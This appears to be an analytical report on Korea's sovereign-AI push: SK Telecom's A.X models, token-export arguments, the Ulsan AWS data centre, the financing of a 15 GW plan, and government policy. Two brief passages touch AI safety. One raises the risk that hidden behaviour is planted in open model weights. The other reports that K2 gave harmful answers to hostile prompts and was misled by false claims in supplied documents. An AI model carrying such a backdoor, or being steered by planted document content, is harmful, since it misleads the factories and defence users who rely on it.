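The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told reporters on 20 July 2026 that support on the project's scale would hardly produce a frontier model. Each team was getting between 500 and 735 of Nvidia's B200 processors. He said a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of the newer Vera Rubin processors, which would cost 3.5 trillion won, or close to 4 trillion with the surrounding systems (정 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “베라루빈 1만장 추가 확보 총력”…AI 토큰 수출 국가 전환 의지*).

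The ministry values its processor support for the third round at about 40 billion won per team. Bae's figure is a hundred times that, but it is for buying a cluster, while the ministry's is for renting one for six months. Processor counts give a fairer comparison, and Bae was asking for 14 to 20 times as many, all of them newer. He meant this as a case for more money, but it is also an objection to anyone who promises frontier performance on the present budget, as Yang did.

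Park Yun-kyu heads the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, through which the ministry funds A.X. On 18 November he said it was time to move past a race to build giant models at astronomical cost. He expects the competition to shift to agents and robots that produce results in actual workplaces, according to 최 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 박윤규 원장*.

SK Telecom answers Park with its "teacher model" argument, that small models depend on large ones, and Kim plans a successor with more than a trillion parameters. The argument is correct, but a Korean company could also use a foreign open-weight model as the teacher. The argument therefore answers Park only if there is a separate reason to want a Korean teacher.

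Yoo Kyung-sang, head of SK Telecom's AI model business, agreed with Bae that Korea should attempt a frontier model. He wanted the government to be the first customer while companies led the commercial side, according to MoneyToday's *SKT AI CIC Head Yoo Kyung-sang*. This would give the state something in return for its spending, but also guarantee sales for a model that might not win them otherwise.

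### Replies: language, closed networks, cost and export controls

Better performance in Korean is the most familiar reason to build a Korean model, but that reason is getting weaker. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with less than half of K2's parameters, came within two points of K2 on two of three Korean tests and beat it on the third. On SK Telecom's own Korean tests, K2 led Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 in common sense and following instructions, but trailed GLM-5.1 on long documents and both models in science and mathematics.

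A better argument is that SK Telecom's models need fewer tokens for Korean text. A sample of general Korean took about 527 tokens with K1's tokenizer, which K2 also uses, compared with 812 with one of OpenAI's and 906 with Qwen3's. At equal prices per token, a Korean user of A.X would pay about 35% less than with OpenAI's tokenizer for the same text. But prices are not equal, and a foreign supplier with a cheaper model could easily make up the difference.

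The defence ministry and factories have a more practical need. They need to run a model on their own machines without sending secrets outside. SK Telecom has supplied K1 to the defence ministry in three compressed versions and wants to supply K2. The steelmaker KG Steel began testing a light model based on K2 at its Dangjin plant in June 2026. When a production line stops, a worker describes the fault in ordinary Korean, and the system finds similar past cases and suggests what to check first.

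Jeong Chun-ho, who runs the trial for KG Steel, said the model could cut the time needed to fix a fault by about 30% on average (홍 (2026), in *KG스틸, SKT 독자 AI모델로 설비 오류 대응 30% 줄였다*). Workers previously searched through personal computers and old documents, or relied on memory. Almost any decent search system might have saved time, so the figure doesn't show that the model had to be Korean. Jeong said he preferred a Korean model because workers pronounce English, German and Japanese technical terms in a Korean way, and because he worries about depending on American companies and about the data security of Chinese models.

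The worry that Chinese models will leak data is weaker than it sounds, because a factory can run DeepSeek's open weights on a closed network, just as it can run A.X, without any data leaving the building. The remaining risk is that a developer has hidden unwanted behaviour in the weights. This is hard to detect from outside, so a defence ministry has good reason to pay for a model whose developer it can question about the training.

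Korean origin doesn't make K2 safe, though. SK Telecom tested it on 224 hostile Korean prompts, and K2 gave harmful answers to 12.1% of them when it replied directly. When it reasoned first, the rate was 33.9%, compared with 21.0% for Qwen3.5. In a test of manufacturing knowledge, K2 beat all five rivals, mainly because it was better at declining questions that had no answer. But its score fell from 69.0 to 41.4 when a supplied document contained a false claim. A factory assistant regularly reads supplied documents, and SK Telecom calls this gap its priority for further work.

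Yoo plans to offer customers the cheapest model by compressing A.X and sending simple questions to smaller models. But K2 starts at a cost disadvantage against DeepSeek-V4 Flash because it has 33 billion active parameters, compared with Flash's 13 billion.

Yoo also comes closest to arguing from export controls. He predicts that the United States won't sell its AI models because it wants to keep control of AI, and that some countries can't buy Chinese ones for security reasons. He was describing an export market for SK Telecom, but the reasoning also applies to Korea as a buyer. This seems the best of the four replies. If foreign suppliers cut Korea off, a Korean model somewhat behind the frontier would be far more valuable than you would expect from its benchmark scores, and Korea can't train one quickly. Downloaded foreign weights would offer some of the same protection until they went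 out of date. Korea would need processors to use either, and SK Telecom trained both K1 and K2 on Nvidia's.

### "AI for All"

The government plans to get ordinary people to use Korean models through "AI for All", a public service due to launch in December 2026. The science ministry and Park's agency want it to offer a general chatbot based on Korean models and agents for public services and daily life. SK Telecom is taking part with about 20 partners. In *Beyond Sovereign AI Foundation Model Competition*, Yoo lists finance, transport, media, education and health as the first areas, with tax, administrative services and care to follow. He says its success should be measured by the number of completed tasks rather than the number of conversations.

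The service also helps SK Telecom improve A.X, because its engineers can learn what to fix from failures in real use. The company already has some experience of this with its A. assistant, which has more than 10 million monthly users. The public case is also plausible, since a national model that people use every day is easier to justify than one that mainly enters competitions.

However, Yoo told MoneyToday that SK Telecom is "pragmatic" and will use third-party models where its own don't meet the quality standard. He didn't say whether those would be Korean. Using better models is good for users, but if SK Telecom often uses foreign ones, "AI for All" will do little to reduce the dependence that A.X was supposed to end.

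## The case for Korean computing capacity and exporting tokens

Korean models need processors to run on, and Ryu set out SK Telecom's plan for supplying them in his keynote at the SK AI Summit in November 2024. The plan combined large AI data centres, GPUs for rent and small computing sites inside the mobile network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom unveils plans for AI Infrastructure at SK AI Summit 2024*.

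The large data centres were for training and running big models. Each would draw more than 100 megawatts (MW) at first and could later grow to a gigawatt (1,000 MW). Ryu wanted them outside Seoul, where they could get power more easily and connect to undersea cables. Chey had already proposed a data centre to Amazon that June, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025), and SK is now building it in Ulsan.

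Renting was the quick remedy for the domestic GPU shortage, because start-ups could use GPUs by the hour without buying them. SK Telecom planned to convert a data centre in Gasan, Seoul, and to offer Nvidia's H100 from December 2024 and the newer H200 from March 2025. In August 2025 it opened Haein, a cluster of more than 1,000 B200 processors. The science ministry chose SK Telecom as a supplier of rented GPUs for the national foundation-model project, in which the company was also competing.

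The small sites, which Ryu called "Edge AI", would put computing power in the phone network. A robot or security camera could then get answers faster than from a distant data centre, and use a larger model than its own chip could run. SK Telecom was testing the idea in six areas, including healthcare. This part of the plan seems to have progressed the least. In September 2026 Ha Jung-woo was still proposing something similar, small data centres beside industrial parks.

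### The token-export speech

By July 2026 Ryu was presenting computing capacity as an export industry. He told the American Chamber that exports had fed Korea for 60 years, from shoes and bags to ships, cars and chips, and that the next export would be tokens, which have no weight or volume. He called tokens the new oil, and Korea can produce them even though it has no oil of its own.

Ryu expected demand to soar because AI agents and robots don't sleep. He also invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of a resource may rise when it becomes cheaper to use. But greater use may not bring in more revenue. If the price of a token falls by 90%, revenue grows only if buyers use more than ten times as many tokens.

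Tokens are also less interchangeable than oil. A refinery can replace one barrel with another of the same grade, but a token from a strong model can be worth far more than one from a weak model. A.X K2 is well behind the frontier, so many foreign customers of Korean data centres would want tokens from foreign models, and the developers of those models would take part of the price.

Ryu's next premise was that Korea supplies about 80% of the world's HBM but spends the proceeds on buying the finished product, tokens, from abroad. The 80% figure is about right. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK hynix accounted for 62% of HBM shipments and Samsung for 17% in the second quarter of 2025.

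Ryu gave no figure for what Korea spends on tokens, and standard trade statistics don't separate AI from other computer services. Koreans do buy a lot of them. OpenAI said in 2025 that Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. But even ten million people paying $20 a month would spend only $2.4 billion a year, while Korea exported more than $170 billion of semiconductors in 2025. Business use would add to that total, perhaps a great deal as AI agents spread. Ryu's point is therefore more convincing as a warning about the future than as a description of Korea's trade today.

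He then argued that leadership in AI depends on who produces tokens cheaply and in volume, as 권 reported. He didn't explain why Korea would be the cheap producer. Electricity, the obvious place to look for an advantage, is a fairly small part of the cost. At about 180 won per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large Korean industrial users pay, a data centre drawing a constant 1 GW would spend about 1.6 trillion won a year on power. SK Telecom says such a centre may cost 70 trillion won to build. If half of that buys chips and servers that last five years, they lose 7 trillion won in value every year.

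The price of processors and how steadily they run therefore matter more than the price of power. SK hynix supplies memory for many of Nvidia's processors, but that doesn't make the processors cheaper for SK Telecom.

Ryu concluded from these premises that Korea should build gigawatt-scale AI factories, develop its own foundation models and attract the AI factories of big foreign companies. He also called for wider use of AI in fields such as health and defence, and for Korean suppliers of power equipment, cooling and next-generation memory. His call for foreign AI factories is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because the foreign companies would sell the tokens their factories produced in Korea.

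### Who controls the Ulsan data centre

Ulsan is the best test of that request because SK has already attracted Amazon Web Services (AWS) there. Ryu spoke at the groundbreaking on 29 August 2025 and said the project could help make Korea the AI hub of the Asia-Pacific region.

SK puts the cost at about 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion). Unnamed sources told KED Global that AWS would contribute $4 billion and several SK companies would also provide resources. If both figures cover the same project, AWS is paying roughly three-quarters of the cost.

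SK Telecom and its subsidiary SK Broadband bought the site from SK Chemicals for 28.3 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan*. SK builds and runs the outer infrastructure. AWS installs and operates the servers and finds and manages the customers, according to The Korea Times' *SK, AWS break ground for AI data center in Ulsan* (2025). The partnership runs for 15 years.

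In its announcement, SK Group (2025) describes "dedicated AWS AI infrastructure and servers" but doesn't name the chip maker or the legal owner of the machines. Ryu had promised 60,000 GPUs, so Nvidia is probably the main supplier, though Amazon also designs its own AI chips. Customers will get AWS products such as Bedrock, which gives access to models from several developers. The arrangement doesn't reserve capacity for A.X or any other Korean model.

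The 900 megawatts reported for Ulsan appears to be a planned expansion rather than capacity already under construction. Chey said on 11 September 2026 that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts". *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported this as capacity under construction, but *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026) described a planned expansion, and *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능* (김, 2026) called it additional capacity. Later news supports the latter two reports. In November, SK Telecom had a building permit for some of the capacity and was still negotiating terms with global customers, according to *글로벌 사업자와 조건 협의 중...SKT, 울산 AIDC 2029년 가동 목표* (정, 2026).

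| Part of the Ulsan site | Capacity | Status in late 2026 | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS project, first phase | about 40 MW | under construction | November 2027 |
| AWS project, complete | 103 MW, including the first phase | under construction | February 2029 |
| Expansion | about 900 MW more | permit for part, customers under negotiation | from 2029 |

SK says the project will strengthen "data sovereignty" by processing Korean AI work inside Korea. A local site helps with speed and with rules that require data to stay in the country, but it gives Korea much less control than the term implies. AWS runs the servers, and American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. If AWS left and took its servers, SK would still have the land, the building, the cooling and a gas-fired power plant next door, but it would need new processors and customers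 before the site could produce any tokens.

SK Telecom's separate project with Nvidia fits Ryu's argument better. In June 2026 the two companies announced a gigawatt-scale "AI cloud" that SK Telecom would build and operate, with the first AI factory due in 2027. NVIDIA (2026) lists sovereign AI among the cloud's uses. Nvidia would supply the processors, the architecture and much of the software, but a Korean company would run the machines and sell the output. SK had already announced an AI factory with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs for its own companies and outside customers (NVIDIA, 2025).

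### The 15-gigawatt plan and its financing

SK Telecom wants to build up to 15 GW of AI data centres in Korea, about 150 times the capacity of the AWS project. It aims to open the first 5 GW in stages from 2029. More than 2 GW of that would be in the southeast, including Ulsan, and 1 GW in the southwest.

At 70 trillion won per gigawatt, the full plan would cost about 1,050 trillion won, roughly 40% of Korea's annual economic output. The AWS project that SK is building now costs about the same per megawatt.

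SK Telecom can't pay for this alone. It has created a wholly owned subsidiary, SK Hyper, to find sites, build substations and power lines, and attract customers. The board approved 750 billion won for it through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. That is about 1% of the cost of one gigawatt. The rest would have to come from partners, long-term customer contracts and project financing, in which lenders rely on the project's future income for repayment.

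Jung Seok-geun, who heads SK Hyper, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that he had begun discussing financing with potential partners. SK had also been talking to OpenAI about a Korean data centre, according to SK Telecom's *SK Group Establishes Foundation for AI Collaboration with Vietnam*.

This way of raising money affects who will control the capacity. Lenders want a large tenant with good credit and a long contract, and the companies that best fit are mostly American. SK Telecom says it wants the southeastern cluster to attract demand from global technology companies. As the plan grows, it will depend more on such tenants unless the government or Korean customers commit to buying a large share.

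### Who should own the factory

Ahn Jae-man is the chief executive of VESSL AI, a Korean company that sells software for running AI systems. In 전자신문's *[AI와 디지털전환] 토큰 수출국이 되려면, 토큰 공장의 진짜 주인이어야* (2026), he supports the national push for data centres but objects that Korean policy doesn't look closely enough at who owns and operates what goes inside them.

Ryu points out that the biggest yearly cost of an AI data centre is the falling value of its GPUs. A company that owns and runs them also learns how to design the network, recover from failures, control power and cooling, and keep expensive machines busy. These skills can't be learned from a manual, so if foreign operators do the work, much of the experience may stay with them. Korea also doesn't need to host the data centres to sell its memory, because the makers earn that money wherever the chips are used.

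Ahn wants the government to score applicants for support on four measures: how many of the processors Korean companies own, how many of the people running the cluster are in Korea, how steadily the equipment runs, and whether Korean software manages it. The software measure would help companies like his own, but the other three are sensible. Ulsan would probably do badly on ownership and software, but could do well on staff if AWS hires locally.

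Ha similarly warned that leasing data centres to big foreign companies would keep little value in Korea. He wanted operators instead to combine Korean technology and AI chips with the country's industrial experience and sell specialised tokens, for instance to run robots in shipyards and car factories around the world. He also said operators should have to use some Korean chips and servers and offer cheap computing to local schools and start-ups in return for power, land, water and tax breaks, as 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다* reported.

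Ha also said that data centres employ few people. SK projects up to 78,000 direct and indirect jobs from Ulsan over time, a figure that must depend heavily on construction, suppliers and later expansion.

Ryu doesn't appear to have answered either man, but SK has a good reply on risk. A company that owns GPUs bears the loss when they become outdated or sit unused. Chey warned at Ulsan that AI could become a bubble if the investment doesn't earn enough. If that happened, AWS would be left with the servers at Ulsan, while SK would have a building and a power connection that another tenant might use. Ahn himself calls foreign investment in Korean clusters a clear achievement.

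Conditions could also drive tenants away. SK said competition within Northeast Asia for the AWS project was fierce, and AWS could presumably have built elsewhere. Ha thinks Korea has to secure data centres by 2029 to capture American and other foreign demand, which leaves the government little time to bargain.

These replies justify having foreign tenants, but the tokens those tenants produce still wouldn't be Korean exports in the sense Ryu needs. If AWS sells computing from Ulsan to a Japanese company, Korea earns rent, taxes and payment for electricity, while AWS keeps the customer and most of the margin. Korea would be exporting something closer to electricity and real estate. That may be a decent business, and it could pay for Korean-owned capacity later if SK chose to spend the money that way.

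### Power and undersea cables

SK Telecom presents Korea's nuclear and gas plants as an advantage. The gas plant next to the Ulsan site can produce 300 MW, plenty for the AWS project but far too little for a site of 1 GW. The national plan is a much bigger problem, because running 15 GW around the clock would take about 131 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a quarter of the roughly 550 Korea uses now. Ha wants investment in generation, power lines and storage, and would make data centres use power from their own region. SK Hyper's work on substations and transmission suggests the company also regards the grid as a serious constraint.

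Ha also worries about undersea cables. He said Korea has too few, especially direct routes across the Pacific, and compared exporting tokens over them to using a dirt road with one or two lanes. He probably overstates the problem for text. A token is only a few bytes, so a fast home connection could carry a trillion tokens a day, which is less than half a gigabit per second before technical overheads. Images, video and sensor data need far more, and any exporter needs spare routes in case a cable breaks.

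Delay may be a harder limit. A signal takes more than a tenth of a second to cross the Pacific and back, which is fine for writing a report or code but too slow for controlling many robot movements. Ha wants data centres close to Korean factories for this reason. An American shipyard would have the same reason to use an American data centre, so the robot tokens he hopes to export may be among the hardest to sell from Korea.

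### How the argument relates to government policy

Company and government language about tokens became very similar in the summer of 2026:

- 7 June: Nvidia and SK Telecom described AI factories that "manufacture tokens".
- 2 July: Ryu called on Korea to become a token exporter. Reports that day already mentioned SK's 15 GW plan.
- 5 July: SK Telecom published the plan in full and linked it to the government's aim of making Korea one of the top three AI powers.
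- 20 July: Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon spoke of turning Korea into a token-exporting country, as 정 reported.
- 29 July: Bae called AI data centres "token factories" at the launch of the government's AI data-centre alliance, which had headline figures of 18.4 GW and 550 trillion won.

The order of events doesn't show that Ryu persuaded Bae. Both men could have taken the vocabulary from Nvidia, which had used it for years. Korea had also unveiled an AI investment plan of about 4,700 trillion won in June, before Ryu spoke, according to President Lee Jae-myung's speech in *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026). The government and SK clearly want many of the same things. Lee visited the Ulsan site on 21 November and promised support to speed it up, according to *울산 SK AI데이터센터 찾은 李…“韓 AX는 AI 고속도로가 열 것* (최, 2026).

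The alliance's figures come to about 30 trillion won per gigawatt, less than half of SK Telecom's estimate, possibly because they leave out much of the computing equipment. If so, the headline sum omits the part of the data centre whose ownership matters most.

SK Telecom has a modest role in the government's own computing programmes. It supplies rented GPUs for the national project, but in 2025 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy and operate about 13,000 GPUs with public money. SK Telecom also isn't leading the National AI Computing Center, a public-private project planned for Haenam in the southwest. Two tenders for the centre drew no bids, and in October 2025 a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, made the only offer. These projects are smaller than the 15 GW plan, but they give Korean companies experience running the processors, which Ahn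 fears the country will miss at sites like Ulsan.
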